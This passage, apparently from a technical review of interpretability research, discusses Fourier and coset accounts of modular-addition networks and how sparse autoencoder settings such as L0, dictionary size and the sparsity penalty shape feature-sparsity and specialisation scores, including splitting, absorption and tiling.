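Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both earlier groups had missed. The matrices of a representation can map a finite set of vectors onto itself, such as five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron's input weights fit this structure if and only if they satisfy both the representation description and the coset description, so each earlier group had found part of the structure.

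Wu and colleagues then tested the explanations by turning them into programs that guarantee a minimum accuracy for a network without trying every input. A good explanation should make this possible, because it shows which checks are redundant. On 100 networks, the coset explanation guaranteed 0% for all of them. The new explanation guaranteed nearly 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation, because the translation into a program may have been too cautious.

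Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain, and got results in the same direction. The interventions therefore distinguish between the accounts less well than they seemed to. All of the networks still matched both descriptions of the weights, including those whose algorithm Wu and colleagues could not explain.

### The approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem

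*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) tries to bring these accounts together. It starts from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and the answer is the one number in both cosets. This method needs a modulus that is a product of smaller coprime factors, such as 91 = 7 × 13, and a prime modulus has no such factors.

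McCracken and colleagues expected networks to use the theorem when the modulus allowed it. The networks were biased toward frequencies that divide the modulus, but they often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that don't divide it. The neurons for the two kinds of frequency looked much the same, which suggested a looser notion of coset.

Take frequency 11. If the modulus is 66, the wave cos(2π × 11x/66) repeats every six numbers, so it equals 1 at 0, 6, 12 and so on up to 60. These numbers form an exact coset. If the modulus is 67, the wave no longer repeats exactly, but it changes slowly in steps of six:

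| x | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modulus 66 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modulus 67 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.961 |

Each frequency has its own step size, and an approximate coset is a run of numbers reached by taking steps of that size in either direction, wrapping round at the modulus. With modulus 67, the wave at that frequency is positive on a run of 33 numbers. Neurons of one frequency pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer. The output layer combines the frequencies so that only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

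The evidence covers networks with one to four layers and many training settings. McCracken and colleagues replaced first-layer neurons with ideal waves, which usually did not reduce accuracy. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.

The account unifies Clock and Pizza by treating them as two ways of carrying out one abstract algorithm. It therefore leaves out how a network forms the sum, which is what that dispute was about. Its extension to every group is a conjecture. For a prime modulus, the account also leaves the list of features unchanged, because each frequency has its own step size, up to direction. Listing the step sizes is therefore equivalent to listing the frequencies.

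### Why some networks use every frequency

McCracken and colleagues also help to explain why frequency counts vary so much. Mehendale and Chopra's results had suggested that a learned embedding makes a network sparser. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer learned all of the roughly p/2 frequencies when given one-hot inputs (each number is a list of zeros with a single 1), but only a handful when given a trainable embedding. Adding a second hidden layer similarly reduced the number of frequencies, even without an embedding.

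Theory explains why the simplest networks use the full set of frequencies. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, prove that a wide enough network with one hidden layer must use every frequency, with one frequency per neuron, to reach the largest possible margin (the correct logit minus the highest wrong one) for its weight size. For two inputs and neurons that square their input, 4(p − 1) neurons are enough, or 448 for p = 113. Li, Liang and colleagues also trained a network with 2,944 neurons to add four numbers modulo 47, and its neurons spread almost evenly over all 23 frequencies. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same even spread in a generalised version of modular addition, and the network that He and colleagues trained also used the full set.

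A good margin doesn't require the full set, however. McCracken and colleagues consider m randomly chosen frequencies of equal strength. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit leads every wrong one by more than δm if

m > [2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Six frequencies are enough for a 90% chance of a lead above 0.1m when the modulus p is 113, and 13 are enough when p is a million. The number needed grows with the logarithm of p. The number of frequencies in trained MLPs and transformers with embeddings also closely followed a logarithmic curve as p increased.

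The theorem shows that a few frequencies can be enough, but it doesn't explain why an embedding or an extra layer leads a network to use only a few. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. Sager and colleagues found that the learning rule can also change the number of frequencies. A network's sparsity therefore depends partly on its architecture and training.

### How many explanations fit a tiny network

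Better experiments might settle disputes about algorithms if they always singled out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether researchers' current standards can single out one explanation. They trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and return 0 or 1. Their main example was XOR, which returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search all its parts.

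In one search, Méloux and colleagues started from the network, listed every subnetwork, and kept the 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logic gate consistent with its activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total, even without counting a swap of 0 and 1 as a new reading.

The other search began with two candidate algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates in different ways. The researchers looked for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps. To count as a match, changing the neurons always had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

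As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 in the other search. No network had a unique interpretation as logic gates. There were also multiple explanations for the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, where 3,209 subnetworks reproduced the behaviour.

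These numbers don't transfer directly to modular addition. XOR has four input combinations, whereas addition modulo 113 has 12,769, and an explanation has to fit all of them. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, so more demanding behaviour may rule out some alternatives. Still, the experiment shows that more than one explanation can pass a strict causal test. Méloux and colleagues note that this may not matter for predicting or controlling a network. It matters more for identifying which algorithm the network runs.

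### Do the frequencies survive the disputes?

The evidence largely supports one defense of the ground truth, that these disputes concern the algorithm much more than the frequencies. Clock and Pizza begin with the same circles, and their logit formulas share the factor cos(w(a + b − c)). Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues sort neurons by frequency before they compare the two. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circular arrangement a robust empirical regularity and cites seven supporting studies, including Nanda's and Zhong's. The frequencies also avoid one form of the uniqueness problem, because a fixed set of weights has only one Fourier expansion, while two SAEs fitted to the same activations can give different lists of features.

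The reply is strongest for a prime modulus, where there are no exact cosets that could form a rival list of features. For permutations, the dispute over the algorithm also affects which features are counted. The group of permutations of five items has 156 subgroups, each with its own cosets, but only seven irreducible representations. Stander and colleagues found neurons that detected cosets of the same kind but concentrated on different representations in different runs. These neurons have the same feature if features are defined by cosets, but different features if they are defined by representations, so the sparsity score depends on which account is right.

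Even with a prime modulus, some networks and neurons don't fit the list of known features. Zhong and colleagues found networks whose embeddings formed lines or looping curves instead of circles. McCracken and colleagues found that a few neurons in very wide networks learn waves halfway between two whole-number frequencies. The Fourier transform would put about 40% of such a wave's power in each of the two neighbouring frequencies, so a neuron with one perfectly regular wave would look unspecialised.

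Like Nanda's transformer, Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network had frequencies in its embedding that contributed little to its answers. Besides its three main circles, it had three more, which gave only 16.7% accuracy on their own. Zhong and colleagues suggest that these extra circles formed early in training, to help with pairs that the main circles handled badly, and later fell out of use. Finding this out required intervening in the network, but not a settled account of the algorithm.

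## How are features inferred in a language model, and what does the method decide in advance?

Researchers can infer a language model's features with an SAE or a probe. Before fitting an SAE, they choose how many latents the dictionary has and roughly how many can be active at once. Before fitting a probe, they choose which concept to look for. These choices affect the resulting sparsity and specialisation scores.

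### The parts of a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has an encoder, which turns a list of activations x into a longer list of latents z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation of x:

z = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c.

E and D are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and σ is a function that sets most latents to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one latent, so the decoder multiplies each active latent's direction by its activation and adds up the results.

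In the basic design, as described by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, σ is ReLU and training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called an L1 penalty, increases with the size of each active latent, and the experimenter chooses its weight λ. Training also keeps each direction in D at length 1. Otherwise, the SAE could reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction by halving its latents and doubling the length of their directions.

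Suppose a feature has strength s on some input, and its direction is perpendicular to those of all the other features. The value of z that minimises (s − z)² + λz is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. The ideal code therefore leaves out features weaker than λ/2 and underestimates the rest by λ/2. Raising λ lowers the number of active latents even though the language model stays the same.

Later designs limit activity in other ways:

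| Variant | How it limits activity | What determines L0 |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Penalises the sum of the latents | The penalty weight λ |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest latents on each input | k |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the B × k largest latents across a batch of B inputs, so some inputs can have more than k | k, as an average |
| JumpReLU | Keeps a latent only if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent | A penalty weight |
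| Matryoshka | Uses one of the rules above, but the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct x without the rest | The rule it uses |

### L0 and dictionary size are settings

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) point out in *Sparse but Wrong* that anyone training an SAE must choose a target L0. With TopK and BatchTopK they set it directly, and with L1 and JumpReLU they adjust the penalty until the SAE reaches it. A reported L0 therefore largely reflects this choice and is weak evidence of how many features the model uses on each input.

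In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) fitted TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents to one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with L0 set to 32, 48, 64 and 80. Explained variance rose from 86.2% to 90.2%. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so the four L0 values reflect the researchers' choices and can't be read as measurements of the layer's sparsity. The explained variance was measured, but it depends on both the model and the SAE's settings.

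Researchers also choose the dictionary size. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, at L0 values from 20 to 1,000, on one layer in each of two language models. They also describe an extreme case in which an SAE with an unlimited dictionary reconstructs every activation perfectly with an L0 of 1. It could do this by giving each activation its own latent, but we would learn nothing about the model from it.

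Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 nevertheless has a correct value, and that SAEs with the wrong L0 mix features together. If so, we could learn something about the model from a well-chosen L0. Their best evidence comes from artificial data in which an average of 11 planted features were active per input. The L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed near 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

For language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured how much the latents' directions overlap, since latents that mix the same features should point in similar directions. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, overlap rose sharply when L0 fell below about 200. Probes that read a few latents also did best near 200. But in one layer of Gemma, overlap was almost flat over a wide range above 200, and they recommend the method more for ruling out bad values of L0 than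 for finding an exact one.

Another test on Gemma-2-2B points to a much lower L0. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents that detect a word's first letter. The cleanest ones came from SAEs with an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. The two studies used different SAEs and different tests, so neither refutes the other. Still, a researcher reporting the model's "true" L0 would have to choose between values that differ severalfold.

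### Scores that depend on the length of the list

Even with L0 fixed, the Gini coefficient depends on how many features are available, as it did for frequencies. If m of n entries are equal and the rest are zero, it is

G = 1 − m/n.

If m of the n entries in a list are equally strong and the rest are zero, the Gini coefficient is one minus the density, where the density is m/n. Five key frequencies among 56 give a coefficient of 0.911. If the same five strengths were in a list of 16,384 entries, the coefficient would be 0.9997, even though the network would be the same.

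This behaviour is intentional. According to *Sparsity Measure of a Network Graph* (2016), Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008), and only the Gini coefficient met all six of their criteria. One criterion, called "Babies", requires the score to rise when zeros are added to the list, just as income inequality rises when babies with no income are added to a population. This makes sense if the zeros stand for real members of the population. The 51 unused frequencies are real members in the sense that the network could have used them, but the zeros in an SAE's list are there because someone chose a large dictionary.

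Density has the same problem. An SAE with 65,536 latents, 50 of which are active on an average input, has a density of 0.08%. The modular addition network uses the same five frequencies on every input and has a density of 8.9%. The language model seems 117 times sparser on each input, although it has ten times as many active features.

A larger modulus would reverse the ranking. McCracken and colleagues calculate that about 13 frequencies are enough for a good margin when p is around a million. With about 500,000 frequencies available, the density would be 0.003%, and the addition network would look about 29 times sparser than the language model.

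IPR avoids this problem because unused entries don't affect it, but it still depends on how the active part of the list is divided. If every active latent were replaced by two latents of equal strength, IPR would halve, and SAEs do divide features in this way.

### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting happens when several narrow latents replace a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that becomes separate latents for question marks, full stops and commas. The paper cites Leask and colleagues, who found that when a dictionary doubled in size, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts. The others represented mostly the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, but more sparsely.

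Splitting affects a specialisation score differently depending on whether the researcher starts from the latent or from the concept. Suppose a concept splits into three latents, each of which activates on a different third of its occurrences. Each latent has perfect precision, because it activates only when the concept is present. But its recall, the share of the concept's occurrences it detects, is only a third. F1, the usual combination of the two, is

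F1 = 2 × 1 × ⅓ / (1 + ⅓) = 0.5.

The latents look perfectly specialised, while the concept seems to have no good latent of its own.

A known list of features prevents some of this confusion. In the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, 44 neurons specialised in frequency 14 and were counted as having one feature. If 44 latents in an SAE shared a feature, the dictionary would list 44 features, and the researcher would have to discover that they were the same.

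Feature absorption is harder to notice. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in a Gemma-2-2B SAE that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it didn't activate on "short". Another latent, which detected the word "short", activated instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. That component was about a fifth as large as in the first latent, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

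The sparsity penalty encourages this. Let u be the direction for "starts with S" and v the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" has both features, so its activation is u + v. An SAE can represent it in two ways:

| | Latents active | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate latents for u and v | 2 | 2λ |
| One latent with direction (u + v)/√2 | 1 | 1.41λ |

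Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second. The "starts with S" latent then has to stay off for this word, or the reconstruction would include that feature twice.

Absorption lowers the recall of the general latent and can make the specific latent look more specialised than it is. The "short" latent activates only on forms of "short", so a description based on those examples would fit perfectly, yet the latent carries two features. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. SAEs with a low L0 also tended to learn first-letter latents with high precision and low recall, while those with a high L0 tended to learn ones with low precision and high recall. The experimenter's choice of L0 therefore also affects how specialised the latents appear.

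### Disagreement between training seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much an SAE's list of features changes when only the random seed changes. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the encoder and decoder both gave the same match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They found that 42% of latents were shared for SAEs with about 32,000 latents on Pythia 160M, a small research model, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger Meta model. Many unshared latents still had convincing descriptions.

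Gerasimov and colleagues found better agreement between runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and on average a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Their matching rule was looser, because it compared only decoder directions, and their dictionaries were much smaller. Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap falls as dictionaries grow, so the two results are compatible.

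The latents that fail to reappear also contribute less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents. Most of an SAE's reconstruction may therefore be reproducible even when many of its latents are not.

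Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not random noise, but their individual directions changed. A specialisation score can change with those directions, as it did for the rotated neurons described earlier.

The average score also depends on the proportion of unstable latents. Automatic descriptions of stable latents received a perfect score 4.5 times as often as those of unstable ones. The unstable share rose from 5.3% at an L0 of 32 to 11.8% at an L0 of 80. L1 SAEs had hardly any unstable latents, but they explained only 83.3% of the variance, compared with 89.2% for TopK SAEs at a similar L0. Researchers who want a reproducible list may have to accept a worse reconstruction, at least when they train a single SAE by one of these methods.

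### Specialists in two dictionaries

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show that specialisation can be hard to compare even between two language models. They examined how latents affect attention, which moves information between words in a transformer. An attention head computes a query for the current word and a key for each word it could attend to, and attends most to the words whose keys match the query.

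Liu and Deng used only the weights, treating each latent's direction as a query and every latent in the dictionary as a possible key. A latent counted as a query specialist if, in at least one head of the next layer, ten keys together received more than 95% of its attention. On average across layers, 53.82% of latents in Gemma-2-9B and 9.75% in Llama-3.1-8B were query specialists.

The Gemma dictionary had 16,384 latents and the Llama dictionary had 32,768, and Liu and Deng suggest that this difference may account for some of the gap. If both models had the same number of specialists, doubling the dictionary would halve the percentage. But half of Gemma's 53.82% is 26.9%, still well above Llama's roughly 10%. Gemma also had more specialists per layer, about 8,800 compared with 3,200 in Llama, so dictionary size alone can't explain the gap.

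Attention is also harder to win in a larger dictionary, because all the keys compete for it. Suppose one key's score exceeds every other key's by 12.65. The attention formula uses exponentials, so this key receives

e^12.65 / (e^12.65 + n − 1)

of the attention, where n is the size of the dictionary. This is 95% for n = 16,384 but only 90.5% for n = 32,768. A latent that just passes the test in the smaller dictionary would fail it in the larger one with exactly the same scores.

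Liu and Deng's other explanation is feature splitting. If a direction x splits into two latents αx and (1 − α)x, each latent's attention scores shrink in proportion. With α = ½, the lead of 12.65 would become 6.32, and the winning key's share would fall to about 3% even in the smaller dictionary. But this argument omits a step. Their method rescales each direction to a standard length before computing the scores, which would undo a difference in length alone. Splitting can therefore lower the measured score only if the resulting latents point in different directions, as latents for commas and full stops presumably would.

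The explanation remains a hypothesis because both the models and the dictionaries differ. The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. If ten keys need to account for only 25% of the attention, 79.73% of latents pass in Gemma and 28.83% in Llama, so the ratio falls from 5.5 to 2.8. In at least 93% of pairs in each model, removing a specialist changed the attention pattern more than removing a comparable latent did, so the test does identify latents with real effects. It is uncertain whether the two percentages indicate which model is more specialised. Fitting dictionaries of several sizes to the same model would help to settle this.

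### Probes and what they can show

Probes avoid the problem of an arbitrary dictionary because a researcher chooses the concept first. To build a probe for French, the researcher collects the model's activations on French and non-French text, labels them, and fits weights w and a constant b so that w·x + b is positive when the activation x comes from French text and negative otherwise. The vector w is the inferred direction.

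The concept a probe is trained to detect may not match a single feature in the model. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) gives the example of the letter L, which a model might represent with one feature for the capital and another for the lower-case letter. A probe trained on labels that group the two would combine them into one direction, and the researcher could mistake that grouping for a feature of the model.

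An accurate probe may be relying on information that the model never uses. It may also have learned the task itself, which a control task can reveal. The researcher gives every word an arbitrary label, so that "river" might always be 1 and "table" always 0, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. If it does nearly as well on this task as on the real one, its accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about how the model represents the concept.

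Gerasimov and colleagues used a comparable control for SAEs by fitting them to a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, even though the model had learned nothing. The proportion of stable latents fell sharply, so in this case the problem could be detected from reproducibility but not from the descriptions.

Researchers have to intervene in the model to find out whether it uses the information, because control tasks don't show this. Chanin and colleagues did so for the word "short" by setting latents to zero and measuring how strongly the model still preferred the correct first letter to the others. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they took the probe's "starts with S" direction out of that latent and repeated the test, the effect largely disappeared. This is good evidence that the model uses the direction the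 probe found, at least when asked for the first letter of a word.

k-sparse probing combines the two methods. The researcher picks the k latents that best distinguish examples of a concept, for instance by comparing their average activations with and without it, and trains a probe on those latents alone. If k = 1 works nearly as well as a probe on all the activations, the concept has a latent largely to itself. A jump in accuracy from k = 1 to k = 2 suggests a split, and Chanin and colleagues found such a jump for the letter L, which had separate latents for "L" and "l".

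The result measures how specialised the features are for a given concept, and it depends on the dictionary and the choice of concepts. A version with 113 datasets was the most reliable score in Chanin's audit. Even so, a low score at k = 1 could mean that the model spreads the concept over several features, that the SAE has split it, or that it was never a single feature.

### Is sparsity a good guide to meaning?

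SAEs rest on the assumption that the sparsest accurate description of the activations is also the most meaningful. Bussmann and colleagues call sparsity an imperfect proxy for interpretability. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, makes a similar argument from the philosophy of language, about whether SAE latents could be the basic parts of word meanings.

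In one of Grindrod's examples, a small SAE for coloured shapes might have five latents, for circle, square, red, blue and green, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could instead have six latents, one for each combination of shape and colour, and a blue square would activate only one. L0 falls from 2 to 1, and density on each input falls from 40% to 17%, so both scores improve. But the larger SAE doesn't represent blue as a property that circles and squares can share.

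Accurate reconstruction doesn't show that SAE latents are basic units of meaning. Grindrod imagines printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten strips. Many strips would be interchangeable, and together they could rebuild the words, but they would be parts of the printing, not of the meaning. Grindrod accepts that SAE latents have a stronger claim than the strips because people can often interpret them, but finds most of them too specific to be basic meanings. A random sample from Gemma-2-2B included latents for roofing materials and air conditioning.

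This argument is stronger against latents as units of meaning than against latents as features in the sense used here, because a model could use a very specific property in its later computation even if philosophers would not consider it basic. But the coloured shapes are a problem on either view, because if the model computes with colour and shape separately, a dictionary of combinations gives the wrong features.

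Matryoshka SAEs are an attempt to fix this by changing the training objective. They add up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents. Suppose a latent for female names is among the first 300 and a latent for "Lily" comes later. The first 300 latents have to reconstruct the activation for "Lily" without the later one, so the general latent can't leave a gap there without increasing the error.

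On artificial data with a planted hierarchy, Bussmann and colleagues found that general latents in a Matryoshka SAE stayed active alongside specific ones, whereas those in a standard SAE switched off. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and less overlap between latents, but slightly worse reconstruction. Karvonen and colleagues ranked it first on five of their eight measures, although Chanin later found two of those five unreliable.

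This is a good reply to the claim that sparsity must distort features, because a modest change in training removed much of the distortion. It answers Grindrod less convincingly. He looked at 25 Matryoshka latents and found the early ones somewhat more general but still far from basic meanings. One latent in the most general group was about error handling in a particular kind of code compilation. The experimenter must also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, or a rule for drawing them at random. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cautions that the nested design doesn't guarantee that the same features will appear across training runs or levels of sparsity.

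## Does a sparse autoencoder recover Fourier features from a network that has them?

In a modular addition network, unlike in a language model, a researcher can train an SAE on the activations, without building in anything about waves, and compare its latents with frequencies that other methods have already found. In a 2026 test of this kind, the SAE found the part of activation space that holds the waves, but it divided that space among many narrow latents instead of identifying the individual waves. Covering one continuous feature with many latents is called tiling, and the training objective gives a clear reason to expect it.

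### Why sparse latents divide a circle into arcs

At a single frequency, the network's activations move round a circle in a plane, with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ). Two directions span the plane, but latents can't be negative, so an SAE that represents the circle by its cosine and sine needs four latents, one each for the positive and negative parts of both. Two of the four are active at almost every point, so L0 is 2. A researcher who knew the mathematics would hope that the SAE learned this dictionary.

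Adding directions to the dictionary lowers the L1 norm needed for exact reconstruction and raises the share of variance that a single active latent can explain. Suppose the dictionary has n directions spaced evenly round the circle, with an angle of δ = 2π/n between neighbours. If the SAE rebuilds each point exactly from the two nearest directions, the average L1 norm (the sum of the active latents) is tan(δ/2)/(δ/2). If it uses only the nearest direction, it explains ½ + sin δ/(2δ) of the variance.

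| Latents | Average L1 cost of exact reconstruction | Variance explained by one active latent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 81.8% |
| 8 | 1.055 | 95.0% |
| 24 | 1.006 | 99.4% |

Under an L1 penalty, increasing the number of latents from 4 to 24 reduces the penalty by about a fifth, although the circle and its reconstruction stay the same. Under a limit on the number of active latents, the same increase allows L0 to fall from 2 to 1 with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

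Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. With 4, 8 and 24 latents, the latents' directions spread round the circle and each latent fired only on its own arc. The total loss fell slightly as the arcs became shorter, and the circle could take up dozens of latents before the loss levelled off.

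*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that, under an L1 penalty, adding a direction lowers the loss even when the existing directions already span the feature. The penalty shrinks every active latent by a fixed amount, s. When a cosine latent and a sine latent are both active, the reconstruction falls short by s in each direction, and these shortfalls combine to √2 × s, or about 1.41s, along the diagonal between them. Activating a latent lowers the loss when the shortfall in its direction exceeds s, so a new latent on the diagonal would lower it. As long as the penalty isn't too large, the proof covers any new direction in the plane, as well as features with more than two dimensions. It assumes the best possible latent values for each input, which a real encoder only approximates, and it doesn't cover TopK.

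With TopK, the limit on active latents creates the pressure toward tiling. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structuring Sparsity* that an SAE needs b active latents to describe a b-dimensional feature faithfully, but can approximate it with one latent corresponding to the right neighbourhood. They therefore regard tiling as the predictable result of a method that assumes every feature is a single direction.

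An experiment with planted features supports this. Dalili and Mahdavi counted how many TopK latents accounted for 90% of the SAE's contribution to a feature. With L0 at 64, the count for a 16-dimensional feature was about 32, or two latents per dimension, as in the wave solution. Halving L0 to 32 raised the count to 647 and made the reconstruction worse. The count for a four-dimensional feature stayed near 8 at both settings. So whether a TopK SAE tiles a feature depends partly on L0.

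### When a common feature absorbs the dictionary

Latents used for tiling are not available for other features. Michaud and colleagues model training as a division of N latents among features ranked from the most to the least common. The i-th feature occurs with a probability proportional to i^−(1+α), and giving a feature n latents leaves a loss proportional to n^−β. A large α means that features quickly become rare, and a small β means that each feature keeps rewarding extra latents for a long time. The best allocation is

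nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, where γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β).

If α < β, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to N. If β < α, then γ > 1 and the sum of i^−γ converges, so the few most common features keep a fixed share of the dictionary however large it becomes, and the number of features found grows only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, for instance, making the dictionary ten times as large yields only 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was continuous, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

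Michaud and colleagues leave open whether SAEs on real networks are in this regime. They estimate α at roughly 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly activity falls between the most and least active latents in published SAEs. That estimate looks doubtful, because the slopes they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and in their model the slope equals −(1 + α), which would make α negative. They measured β at about 0.05 for the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, which could take up more than 10,000 latents. A single circle takes up far fewer, because once it has 24 latents, adding more can remove only another 0.6% of the L1 penalty.

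They also found that tiling stopped when the points' distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. The loss then levelled off at about two latents per dimension, which for a circle means four latents, the same number as in the wave solution. A possible reason is that no single encoder threshold gives the same arc at every distance. A latent aimed at θ = 0 has activation max(0, r cos θ − t), where r is the distance from the centre and t is the threshold. If t = cos 30°, the latent fires on a 60-degree arc when r is 1, on a 129-degree arc when r is 2, and never when r is 0.5.

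Michaud and colleagues consider varying distance from the centre the more realistic case for large networks, because features can be present more or less strongly, and they call this arguably their most important observation. The observation doesn't carry over to modular addition, where a key frequency has the same strength on every input. Its circle therefore has a constant radius, which makes it easy for an SAE to tile. The inputs to the neurons of a Pizza network may be an exception, because their distance from the centre depends on a − b. An SAE trained on those inputs might learn the waves, while one trained on a later layer of the same network might tile them.

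### Addition modulo 53

In *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a network that used one hidden layer of 16 activations for two tasks at once. The network added two numbers modulo 53, and it reproduced a list of eight numbers, only two of which were non-zero. The second task supplied eight planted features of the sort SAEs are designed to find.

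Setting the inputs for one task to zero while varying those for the other showed where the network stored each task. Four dimensions held 99.5% of the variance for addition, and the list took up eight. For addition, the network mainly used frequencies 10 and 19, out of 26 available. Removing the addition part of the activations reduced addition to guessing and left the list intact, and removing the list part did the reverse, which confirmed that the two were stored separately.

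The SAE had 28 latents and an L1 penalty. Representing all the known features would have taken only 16 latents, eight for the positive and negative parts of the four waves and eight for the list in the other job. But 22 latents tiled the torus formed by the two circles together, and the other six represented the list. So at most six of the eight planted features can have had their own latent, even though the dictionary had 12 more latents than it needed for all the known features. This resembles the crowding out in Michaud's model. Addition is present on every input, while each number in the list is non-zero on only about a quarter of inputs, if the positions were chosen evenly.

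The 22 latents don't divide up by frequency, since each tile on the torus responds to a position on both circles at once. They are easier to describe by sums. The activations for addition occupy only the four dimensions that waves in a + b require, so they take little more than 53 distinct values, about one for each remainder. If the tiles didn't overlap, each would cover two or three remainders. An SAE with 53 latents available for addition could give every remainder its own latent and reconstruct each activation with only that latent active. Its latents would then represent the possible answers rather than the waves that the network uses to compute them.

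Mackey and colleagues reported this result for one small network and one SAE, and there are no comparable results for TopK or for other settings of the penalty. They trained the network on all the pairs, so it never had to generalise to new ones. They also note that the network had room to store everything without overlap, because the two jobs needed only 12 of its 16 dimensions. That limits how much the result can tell us about language models, but it also means that interference between crowded features can't explain why the SAE failed to list the waves.

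### What tiling does to a specialisation score

A researcher who didn't know about the tiling might score each latent by the share of its variance at its strongest frequency. For one circle, we can calculate exactly how the tiling affects this score. Let θ = 2πkx/p, where x is now the sum. A latent with activation max(0, cos θ − cos φ) fires on an arc of width 2φ.

When φ is 90 degrees, the latent is the positive half of a cosine. Its mean is 1/π and its variance is 1/4 − 1/π², or 0.149. Its component at the base frequency is ½ cos θ, which has a variance of 1/8, so that frequency accounts for 0.125/0.149, or 84%, of the latent's variance. The share is much lower for narrower arcs.

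| Latent | Inputs on which it is active | Share at the base frequency | IPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cosine, if negative values were allowed | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Positive half, 180-degree arc | 50% | 84% | 0.73 |
| 120-degree arc | 33% | 61% | 0.47 |
| 60-degree arc | 17% | 30% | 0.22 |

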